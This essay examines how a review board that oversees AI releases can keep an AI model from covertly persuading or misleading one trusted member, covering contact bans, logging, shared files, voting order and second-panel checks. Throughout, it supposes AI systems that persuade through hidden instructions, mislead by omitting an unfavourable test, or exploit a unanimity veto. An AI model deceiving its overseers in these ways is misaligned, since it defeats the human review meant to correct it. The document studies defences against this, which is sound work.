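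The proposed experiment needs little secrecy. Before volunteers agree to take part, researchers can tell them that an AI may try to mislead one of them, that it may say false things, and that colleagues will report who influenced them. Researchers need to withhold only which volunteer the AI addresses and which answer is right. The warning may make volunteers harder to persuade, but it probably makes the test more realistic, because real reviewers should also be on their guard.

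Akbulut and colleagues told participants about charities, funds and supplements that didn't exist, then debriefed them with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood. Participants in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) could press a "Report Harm" button, which ended the conversation and alerted the researchers.

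In a panel experiment, the trusted member may have led four colleagues to a wrong answer. The researchers should tell them this privately, along with how often others in the same position did so. If the volunteers already work together, nobody should see how colleagues rated them. The researchers should explain each false argument and check a week or two later that nobody still believes it. They should also avoid recruiting people who currently oversee AI systems, and publish the error rates but not the conversations that misled people most effectively.

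### Signs of a bad test

A board is more likely to read about such an experiment than to run one. Several features should make it doubt the result, whether that result is alarming or reassuring:

- The members are strangers, as they were in the groups that Chen and colleagues studied. A group like that has no trusted member.
- The pay rewards agreement. Parisi and colleagues gave more influence over the donations to groups that agreed, and Córdova and colleagues paid a bonus only if all three members chose the best candidate. A lawyer with doubts would lose money by holding out.
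- The whole exercise takes an hour. Parisi and colleagues allowed five minutes for each discussion, while a board may have weeks to open the logs. As Velez and colleagues warn, chatbots that are very persuasive in ideal settings can have much weaker effects in realistic ones.
- The AI argues badly. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that built-in safeguards made their model less engaging on health. A model that half-refuses to argue for a wrong answer will make any panel look robust.
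- The analysis treats five members of one panel as five independent results, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

A finding of no effect is especially doubtful when the study is small. Córdova and colleagues had 46 groups in each arm, enough to detect the large improvement they found. But an experiment with 46 panels per arm would miss a real rise in wrong decisions from 30% to 45% about two times in three.

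## Rules on contact and information

A board will probably have to choose its rules before anyone runs such an experiment. It can settle six of them before it meets. All six are meant to keep an AI from giving one member an argument that the others can't see or check.

### No private contact about a pending case

Under this rule the engineer can still question the model, but only in sessions that his colleagues can attend or read afterwards.

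US federal agencies have had a similar rule since 1976 for formal proceedings, in which the agency must decide on the record of a hearing. Section 557(d) of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the Office of the Federal Register, bans *ex parte* communications, meaning private contact between an interested person and a decision-maker about the merits of a case. The ban applies whichever side starts the contact, and it covers the agency's members, the judge who hears the case, and any other employee who may "reasonably be expected to be involved" in the decision. A board's ban should be equally broad, because one that covered only the chair would still let an AI influence the chair through colleagues or staff.

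An official who takes part in a forbidden exchange must put it on the public record, including a memo on anything said aloud. If a party knowingly broke the rule, the agency can require that party to show why it should not lose its claim as a result. The ban starts no later than when the hearing is announced, or earlier for anyone who knows an announcement is coming.

A dinner in 1981 shows how the rule can fail. The three members of the Federal Labor Relations Authority were deciding how to punish the air traffic controllers' union for an illegal strike. On the afternoon before the dinner, one member, Applewhaite, favoured revoking the union's right to represent the controllers. He then dined with an old friend, Albert Shanker, who led a teachers' union and had arranged the dinner to argue against a severe penalty. They discussed the subject only in the last 15 minutes. Applewhaite spent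 more than two weeks looking for a milder penalty, but eventually voted for revocation.

The appeals court treated Shanker as an interested person in its opinion, published by Justia, although he was not a party to the case. The court's test was whether the contact had "irrevocably tainted" the process, and it let the decision stand because it found that the dinner had not changed the outcome and that Shanker's side had lost anyway. A board can't rely on this kind of remedy because it comes after the decision and depends on someone finding out about the conversation.

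Applewhaite handled another contact better. When the Secretary of Transportation phoned to ask for a quick decision, Applewhaite interrupted and told him to file a written motion. The government filed one, and the union could then respond.

Evidence from finance suggests that such bans can change behaviour. In October 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring companies to release important news to everyone instead of telling favoured investors and analysts first. In *Sell‐Side School Ties*, Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2010) studied analysts with an educational link to a company's senior officers. Before the rule, these analysts' recommendations outperformed others by 9.36% a year. Afterwards the advantage was close to zero, but it stayed large in Britain, which had not changed its rules.

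The SEC's rule worked less well after the SEC lost its first court case under it in 2005, which gave companies less reason to fear it. *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts* (Ali, Durney and colleagues, 2025) found that analysts' reports then moved share prices more, especially when the analysts mentioned a recent meeting with managers. The researchers could not observe the meetings, but they infer that private disclosure returned to roughly its old level and faded only after the SEC resumed enforcement in 2009. The extra private news was more likely to be good news.

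These studies measure leaks of information, not persuasion, and analysts, unlike board members, don't vote. They still suggest that a board needs a penalty it would actually use, such as postponing the case until every member has read the exchange.

Contact bans can also restrict the flow of useful information. *The Effect of Corporate Disclosure Regulation on Managers’ Private Communications* warns that the SEC's rule can discourage useful disclosure and leave markets less informed. A developer might similarly stop mentioning early doubts to a reviewer. Giving the company one simple channel that reaches every member should reduce that risk.

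### Logging and sharing every AI exchange

Applewhaite had told his colleagues about the dinner in advance, but nobody had a record of what Shanker said. Another member misunderstood Applewhaite's account and believed that Shanker had threatened his career. It took an FBI inquiry and a special hearing to establish that there had been no threat.

Conversations with an AI are easier to record. The log should include the engineer's prompts, the replies, the model version, the files the model could read and, if the supplier will provide them, its hidden instructions. Velez and colleagues made a chatbot covertly persuasive with a single undisclosed change to its instructions. They point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could look for it by repeating the same prompts and checking whether the answers change. They did not test this method.

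The main problem is that the log might go unread. The typical conversation in Hackenburg et al.'s experiments had six exchanges. At 294 words a reply, 20 such conversations would contain about 35,000 words from the AI, which would take each colleague more than two hours to read.

One colleague could instead read five of the 20 conversations, chosen at random. If four of the 20 contained something misleading, the sample would include at least one of them 72% of the time. If only one did, the chance would be 25%. The reader would also have to recognise the problem, which is difficult when the AI has misled by omission, for example by answering accurately about eleven tests and never mentioning a twelfth.

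Logging may also make the engineer reluctant to ask basic questions in front of his colleagues. The board could promise to use the logs only to review the case, never to judge his competence.

### The same file for every member

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes advice on medicines from outside committees, and its rules prevent companies from choosing which member receives their written material. Under the rules reproduced by FindLaw, anyone may send information to a committee, but it must go to a designated federal officer and "not directly to a committee member". The FDA then distributes it to every member. Large amounts of data must come with a summary. The official record includes everything the committee considered, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. FDA's *Preparation and Public Availability of Information Given to Advisory Committee Members* (2008) describes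 how companies should prepare their briefing papers for public release.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), these procedures apply only when a committee convenes to do business, and conversations by phone, over meals or while travelling don't count as meetings. Other rules may cover those conversations, but a board that copied only these procedures would have no rule for a dinner like Shanker's.

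A shared file makes it harder for a company to pick the reader most likely to approve and rely on the others to follow, but the others may not read it. *Consensus building* notes that a sponsor who has to share information can explain it carelessly or overload people with it. A company that writes the summary also gets another chance to leave out the twelfth test. The board's own staff should write the summary, working from a complete list of the tests the company ran.

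Members who can't read a test log should still receive it, because they can ask another specialist to check it. This gives more people access to sensitive details, and a company may insist on showing some details only to the group's engineer. In that case, his colleagues should at least know what kind of evidence they haven't seen and how much of his conclusion depends on it.

### Limits on the length and speed of AI arguments

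An AI that had to write at human length and speed was about as persuasive as coached debaters, whom it had outperformed without that limit. Such a limit would therefore reduce the risk without removing it. It would also hinder honest work, because the limited AI's messages averaged about 50 words, and a good explanation of an odd test result may need several hundred.

A limit on each message is also easy to get around. Hackenburg and colleagues' slowed AI kept people talking for about as many turns as the unrestricted one, and over a month an AI could spread a long argument across many short messages. The board could instead limit the number of factual claims in the AI's whole case. If checking a claim takes five minutes and the panel has ten hours, it can check 120 claims.

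The limit should apply only to arguments. If it also covered test data, a company could use it as an excuse to leave out bad results.

### Separate AI tools for separate members

If all five members use the same assistant, one hidden instruction or one error can affect all of them. Using different tools makes this less likely, and when two tools give conflicting accounts of a test log, the members know where to look more closely.

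Choosing different models may not be enough. People on Velez and colleagues' platform could switch between DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet, but the platform itself added the hidden instruction, so switching would not have avoided it. In a separate test, both models changed people's views on basic income when instructed to, by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. Members therefore need tools from different suppliers as well as different models, and the company under review should not supply any of them.

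Even then, the tools may make the same mistakes. If their errors were as correlated as those in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (0.39), two tools would be worth only about 1.4 independent ones. The arrangement also gives confidential papers to more suppliers. It doesn't help members who don't use their tool and wait for the engineer's opinion, so it is most useful to those who form a view before they hear his.

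### Checking claims outside the conversation

The researchers advised people to check GPT-4's claims elsewhere because it argued harder when consultants challenged it. Walsh reports that they also recommend "judge agents", AI systems that criticise another AI's output. The study did not test either measure.

A person who hasn't read the conversation should do at least some of the checking, using the raw logs or a fresh run of the tests. Random sampling is efficient when an AI makes many false claims. If one claim in ten is false, checking 20 at random will find at least one 88% of the time. The checker should also examine every claim the decision depends on, since a single false one could mislead the panel.

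If every claim in an AI's account is true, checking the claims one at a time can't reveal what the AI left out. To find an omitted test, the checker has to start from the full list of tests and look for any the AI didn't mention. This takes longer, and people in a hurry will be tempted to confirm a few easy figures instead.

### Would the board be better off with more contact?

Economic theory offers a serious objection to restricting contact. Caillaud and Tirole prove in *Consensus building* that members never gain on average by barring a sponsor from contacting one of them, if the members are alike or if each would gain more from a good project than lose from a bad one.

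In the earlier example, the engineer approves 40 of 100 releases and the chair follows him, although only 30 of them benefit her. If the panel cuts him off, the company has to give the file to her, and she approves only 30. The ten releases she stops would each have helped him and harmed her. If his gains from them would have been larger than her losses, stopping them leaves the two worse off overall.

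If the members are alike, it doesn't matter which of them reads the file. Cutting one member off then either changes nothing or leaves nobody willing to approve projects, so the group loses good projects as well as bad ones.

On a review board, losses may well be larger than gains, because delaying a useful model loses some months of benefit, while releasing a dangerous one could do lasting harm. If so, stopping those ten releases is an improvement, and the result then applies only if the members are alike.

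The proof also relies on the model's assumption that anyone who studies the file learns the truth. As before, each gain or loss is 1, and reading a file subtracts 0.1. Over the 100 releases, a reliable engineer gains 40, the chair gains 20 after her losses, and his reading subtracts 10, which leaves them 50 ahead together. Each bad release that an AI misleads him into approving lowers their combined total by 2. If he makes this mistake on 25 of the 60 releases he should refuse, their total falls to zero, the same as if they had refused every release unread.

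Sending the company's case to everyone does not silence the company. Caillaud and Tirole add that members who could force a sponsor to communicate would never choose less communication than the sponsor prefers, and would sometimes choose more. Members can get more through a shared file and open question sessions. The result does count against a board that forbids its engineer to question the model without replacing those conversations, because the board would lose evidence that he is best placed to obtain.

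### A member who uses an AI assistant all day

All these rules depend on being able to tell when a conversation is about the case. The engineer may use an AI assistant for his code, email and reading, and that assistant may come from the company under review. He can't log all his work, and his employer probably wouldn't let him share the log with the panel.

The court did not expect Applewhaite to give up his friendships, but it held that he should have ended the conversation when it turned to the case. The engineer could likewise keep his assistant for ordinary work and move anything about the case to a separate, logged account. That account should be with a different supplier and have no memory of his other conversations.

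Some conversations will be hard to classify. A question about how to interpret behaviour that changes during testing may be both part of the engineer's ordinary research and the main issue before the panel. Congress advised officials to treat doubtful contacts as covered by the ban. The engineer could do the same by copying such exchanges into the shared log.

Velez and colleagues' main result is somewhat reassuring, since eight weeks of passing remarks from an everyday assistant had little effect. The overall effect was 0.034 standard deviations, though it may have been larger when the remarks were recent. It was 0.059 among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the week before the final survey, and 0.099 among those with an opening in the last day. These groups were not random, so this is weak evidence for a rule that members stop discussing the case with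 any AI for a week before they record their sealed judgments. A week would not be enough to undo a longer conversation, because over half the effect of the study's paid discussion of social media remained after three weeks.

A ban that starts when the company submits its case will also miss years of earlier use. By then the engineer may already trust the company's models, and a separate account won't change that. He should tell the panel which assistants he relies on and for what. If he depends heavily on the company's models, someone who doesn't depend on them should repeat the tests that matter most to the decision.

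## Rules for discussion, voting and review

If an AI persuades the engineer despite the rules on contact, the result depends on how the panel discusses and votes. Suppose the invented panel decides by vote instead of giving the chair the final say. The lawyer already favours approval, and the AI has persuaded the engineer to favour it too. The chair, the economist and the administrator each independently follow the engineer with probability 0.4.

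Under a three-vote rule, approval needs only one follower, so its probability is 1 − 0.6³, or 0.78. The probability falls to 0.35 under a four-vote rule, which requires two followers, and to 0.06 under unanimity, which requires all three. If the members cast binding sealed votes before the engineer speaks, nobody can follow him, so approval gets only two votes and fails under all three rules.

These rules would block him just as often when he is right as when an AI has misled him. Suppose he decides to support approval in 100 cases, correctly in 90 and because an AI misled him in 10. Under the three-vote rule, the group approves about 71 of the 90 safe models and 8 of the 10 dangerous ones. If the vote must be unanimous, it approves about 6 safe models and fewer than 1 dangerous one. Under both rules, a tenth of the approved models are dangerous.

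A higher threshold makes approvals more reliable only if colleagues follow the engineer more often when he is right than when he is wrong. Suppose they check his reasons, and this raises each colleague's chance of following him to 0.6 when he is right and lowers it to 0.2 when he is wrong.

| Rule | Approval if colleagues don't check | Approval if they check and he is right | Approval if they check and he is wrong |
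|---|---|---|---|
| Three votes of five | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Four votes | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Unanimity | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Binding sealed votes before he speaks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The example also assumes that the three colleagues decide separately. If they all wait to see what the others do and then vote together, the probability of approval is 0.4 under all three thresholds. Bad approvals under unanimity are then about six times as likely as when members decide separately, so a board that raises its threshold also has to stop members copying one another.

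Unanimity also gives every member a veto, which an AI could exploit to defeat a motion. If the motion is to suspend a model already in use, persuading one member could be enough to keep the model running. The higher threshold should therefore apply to the riskier option, however the motion is worded.

### Writing before talking

The best test of discussion after sealed judgments comes from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), whose reviewers write their reviews separately before they discuss a paper. In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020), Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues studied 1,544 papers on which reviewers disagreed. They asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion for about half of the papers and the least favourable reviewer to open it for the rest.

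The requests made a large difference to who spoke first. On a six-point scale, the reviewers who opened discussions had given an average score of 4.03 in one group and 2.76 in the other. Yet the conference accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% in the second. That difference could be due to chance, and if people followed the first speaker, we would expect the first group to have the higher acceptance rate.

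Earlier experiments found that the first proposal in a discussion often predicts the outcome. But in two of them, the first speakers had chosen to go first, so they may have been more assertive. Writing reviews may also have protected the ICML reviewers from the first speaker's influence, but the trial had no comparison group without written reviews. The trial varied who spoke first but not whom the others trusted.

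Reading out a board's sealed judgments at the start of a meeting is probably a mistake. A facilitator could keep them sealed until the members have gone through the evidence. In *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt report four experiments using problems that people can solve only by combining facts that different members hold. People who learned their colleagues' preferences at the start were less likely to find the right answer, because they paid less attention to the facts that came up afterwards. In some of the experiments the preferences were invented, so the harm didn't depend on what colleagues really thought. Mojzisch told the British Psychological Society that 90% of group discussions begin with members exchanging preferences.

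Some boards might also want members to think a case through with an AI before they meet. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* tested this with 391 groups of three. Before discussing a policy, members either spent seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and ask questions, answered similar questions alone in writing, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on discussion quality than the video groups, so about 62% of chatbot groups beat the median video group. Answering the questions in writing made no detectable difference.

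The gain came from groups whose members initially disagreed. An AI model assigned the score based on things such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. The score doesn't measure whether a group decides well.

The chatbot also affected when people changed their ratings. Before the discussion began, 30% of those who had used it had already changed theirs, compared with 17% of those who had watched the video, although by the end all groups had shifted by about the same amount. If a board collects sealed judgments only after a session like this, the AI may already have influenced them. Members should also record a sealed judgment before the session.

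### Who should speak first

In capital cases, the judges of the ancient Jewish high court, the Sanhedrin, spoke in order of seniority, starting with the most junior, so that nobody would have to contradict a superior. In *Information aggregation in debate*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001) asked when this rule works. In their model, each member has one private clue about the right decision, and everyone knows how reliable each member's clue is. Members want to look well informed, so they report their clue honestly unless the group already leans so far one way that a contrary clue is probably wrong. In that case, they repeat the prevailing view.

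Suppose the engineer's clues are right 80% of the time and his four colleagues' 65% of the time, and the panel starts out thinking a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the engineer speaks first and calls it safe, the panel is 80% sure that it is. No colleague's clue is strong enough on its own to outweigh his, so all four agree with him even if each has seen signs of a fault.

Having the engineer speak last doesn't help this panel. Once two of the other members agree, the panel is about 78% sure, and the remaining two repeat what they have heard. The engineer's clue outweighs two of theirs, so the panel still does whatever he recommends.

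The panel does best when its most trusted member speaks third. If the first two colleagues call the model safe and he reports a fault, the three reports nearly cancel out, so the last two colleagues can report what they saw themselves. The panel overrules him if all four disagree with him. This order raises the share of correct decisions from 80% to about 82%. If an AI has misled him, his colleagues correct the decision 18% of the time, but never under either of the other orders.

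Simultaneous sealed statements do equally well here, provided that whoever combines them knows how reliable each member is. They can fail when the panel already has a strong expectation. If everyone starts out 70% sure that the model is safe, a member who has seen signs of a fault will still write "safe" on a signed form, because she thinks her clue is probably wrong. If the engineer reports a fault first, the panel's confidence that the model is safe drops to 37%, and she will then report her clue too. A form that asks members what they saw, as well as their verdict, might bring out such clues earlier.

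Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that some groups of five or more have no speaking order that brings out all the useful evidence. They also show that replacing a member with a better-informed one can make the group's decisions worse, because the others fall silent sooner. A board would have to know its members' reliability quite precisely to find the best order, so collecting written views is usually more practical.

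*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* examined how the panel that advises the FDA on heart and circulation devices voted between 1997 and 2005. When the panel split, members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to vote with the minority. Early speakers may have shaped the majority view, although the pattern could also reflect how the FDA assigned seats. The pattern appeared even at meetings where everyone voted at once, so simultaneous voting may not undo influence from the discussion.

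### Simultaneous votes, secret votes and Delphi rounds

In 2007 the FDA's advisory committees switched from sequential to simultaneous voting. Unanimous results fell from about 45% of questions to 26%. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change to estimate that about half of panellists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes went the other way, and that they did so in about 9% of sequential votes. On a panel of eleven, that is about one vote, enough to change a close decision.

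These figures depend on a statistical model of why people vote as they do, and less agreement doesn't prove that decisions improved. Still, voting simultaneously takes almost no extra effort and removes the most obvious opportunity to copy another member's vote.

The FDA change didn't test secret ballots, since researchers can see how individual panellists voted. A secret ballot could help a lawyer who privately doubts the engineer but doesn't want to offend him. But it would also let a persuaded member avoid explaining a change of mind. A board could get most of the benefit by keeping votes secret until everyone has voted and then asking each member for written reasons.

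In *Delphi rounds*, members send anonymous estimates and reasons to a facilitator, who circulates a summary and asks for revised estimates. If four members put the risk of a serious fault at 30% and a misled engineer puts it at 10%, the median stays at 30% and the average falls only to 26%. In the earlier example of repeated averaging, the same 20-point shift eventually moved every member's estimate by 15 points. But the engineer has just as little influence on the summary figures when he is the only one who has understood the logs, so members need to see his reasons as well as his estimate.

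The closest recent evidence comes from AI models rather than people. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of models estimated quantities and rated papers, discussed them, and then privately gave new answers, which were more accurate on average. However, the models talked to each other directly, which Delphi rounds are meant to avoid.

People can come to agree more without becoming more accurate. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a study in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care. Discussion brought the assessments within a pair closer together, but not closer to those of other pairs. The same may be happening when a board's estimates converge over several rounds.

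### Someone to argue the other side

Groups have long appointed one member to argue against the majority, but the results are often disappointing. The appointed member may not believe the argument, may annoy powerful colleagues, and can't voice doubts that others have kept to themselves. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested whether an AI could do the job better.

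In one study, 96 people worked in groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" whose role led them to prefer a different option from the seniors. The seniors also decided whether the junior should get a bonus. Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In some groups, the AI regularly raised counterarguments of its own. In others, it also reworded any private messages the junior sent it and posted them as its own opinions.

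Counterarguments from the AI raised juniors' satisfaction with the decision by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. The private channel backfired, and juniors who had it felt about 1.4 points less safe speaking up than they did without AI, partly because they watched the seniors dismiss their ideas. One senior said they "just kind of ignored" the AI's input because it came from an AI.

Across the experiment, groups chose the seniors' preferred option about 80% of the time. The tasks, such as choosing whom to promote, had no right answer, so nobody can tell whether the groups should have given the doubts more weight. The private channel was meant to stop an unusual opinion from revealing its author, which can also happen in Delphi rounds with a small panel. On this evidence, passing a doubt through an AI protects the doubter's identity but makes the doubt easier to ignore.

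A real opponent may work better than an assigned attitude. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges became more accurate after a debate between opposing sides but not after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Judges who started out unsure seemed to improve more, though that difference could be due to chance.

An engineer who reports to the panel after a month with the model is in much the same position as the single adviser. To turn the report into a debate, the panel would need a second specialist with the same access to the logs and enough time to build a case for refusal. Asking the administrator to play devil's advocate for ten minutes would not be enough.

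### What unanimity protects against

The example of the three followers assumes that members copy a colleague with some probability. In *Modes of Persuasion Toward Unanimous Consent*, Bardhi and Guo assume instead that members reason perfectly, and still find a large difference between unanimity and every lower threshold. In their model, a sponsor designs tests of a project and privately recommends approval or refusal to each member. Members know how the tests work, and each cares about a different possible harm.

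Suppose the sponsor needs only one of two members to approve. It recommends approval to both almost every time, whether or not the project is harmful. Very occasionally it recommends approval to only one of them, far more often when the project is good for both. A member who receives a recommendation to approve knows her vote matters only if her colleague refuses. In that rare case the project is almost certainly good, so she approves. Her colleague reasons the same way, and the sponsor wins approval for nearly every project.

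The same method works if the sponsor needs three votes out of five, because the sponsor can usually aim for four or five so that no single vote is decisive. It fails when the vote must be unanimous, because each member's vote is then decisive if all the others approve, and the sponsor has to satisfy the most demanding member.

If each member sees evidence only about her own concern, the sponsor may even do best by telling the strictest members the whole truth, since their approval then convinces the rest. Bardhi and Guo call these strict members "information guards". The most lenient members simply approve. Under unanimity, the strictest member can therefore become the trusted member, regardless of the results of the questionnaire on influence, and the board should give that person the best access to evidence.

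The model assumes that the sponsor never lies about its tests, so an AI that hid the twelfth test could still get past an information guard. It also assumes that voters can read the evidence without effort, so adding a voter always makes approval harder, unlike in Caillaud and Tirole's example of a second veto-holder.

The method that defeats lower thresholds relies on private recommendations based on evidence about everyone's concerns, so a board that wants to keep a three- or four-vote rule can protect itself by giving every member the same file. Under unanimity, members in this model gain nothing from seeing one another's recommendations or voting in a particular order, because each already votes as though all the others had approved.

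### Drawing members by lot

An AI can't single out a board member to persuade in advance if the board hasn't chosen that member yet. If the board picks its technical member at random from three qualified engineers after the company submits its case, someone who has spent months persuading one of them has a one-in-three chance of finding that engineer on the panel. Random selection protects the board less if all three use the same company's model every day. A drawback of rotating members is that newcomers may rely more heavily on whoever has served longest.

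No study appears to have tested whether rotation or random selection protects a board from persuasion. But there is good evidence that who is selected can decide the result. In 2021 NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, sent a random tenth of its submissions to two committees that did not know about each other. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%.

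About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other, and 15% of rejected papers would have been accepted. If a new panel also had a 15% chance of reversing a refusal, a company that resubmitted the same case to three new panels would succeed about 39% of the time without persuading anyone. This assumes that every case has the same chance, and in practice weak cases would do worse. A board that draws its members by lot should still send a resubmitted case back to the same panel or require new evidence.

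### Checking decisions with a second panel

A second panel can catch wrong decisions caused by one persuaded member, as long as it doesn't know the first panel's verdict or rely on the same AI tools. But honest panels also often disagree, as the NeurIPS results show. An earlier version of the experiment, in 2014, had similar results, with the panels disagreeing on 43 of 166 papers.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reanalysed the 2014 scores and estimated that about half of the variation came from personal opinion, after adjusting for strict and generous reviewers. In the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior reviewers about papers on which the committees had disagreed. The reviewers called the paper borderline in 48% of answers, stood by the original decision in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in only 7%. Sometimes one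 committee had found a serious error that the other had missed.

Agreement within a panel does not make its decision reliable. On 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. Two panels that agree can also both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that agree perfectly because both judge papers by the number of references.

Swayed decisions are probably rare, so most alarms will be false. Suppose an AI has swayed 2% of a board's decisions, and a check catches 80% of those but also raises an alarm on 10% of sound decisions. Out of 1,000 decisions, the check flags 16 of the 20 swayed ones and 98 of the 980 sound ones. Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, are real. If the board instead treated every disagreement between panels as an alarm, and honest panels disagreed 23% of the time, the share of real alarms would fall to about 7%.

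An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look at the evidence and the contact logs before anyone accuses the engineer. If this second check is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, about 57% of the decisions that fail both will have been swayed. However, the two checks together catch only 64% of swayed decisions, compared with 80% for the first check alone.

Having a second panel review a random sample of cases suits a conference with thousands of papers better than a board with a dozen cases a year. If an AI swayed 2% of the board's cases, that would be about one every four years, and a panel that reviewed a random quarter of all cases would see one about every 17 years. A small board would do better to choose which cases the panel reviews. The strongest candidates are releases that nobody can reverse, and approvals that passed only because members abandoned their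 sealed judgments after the trusted member spoke. For both, the panel should report before the release goes ahead.
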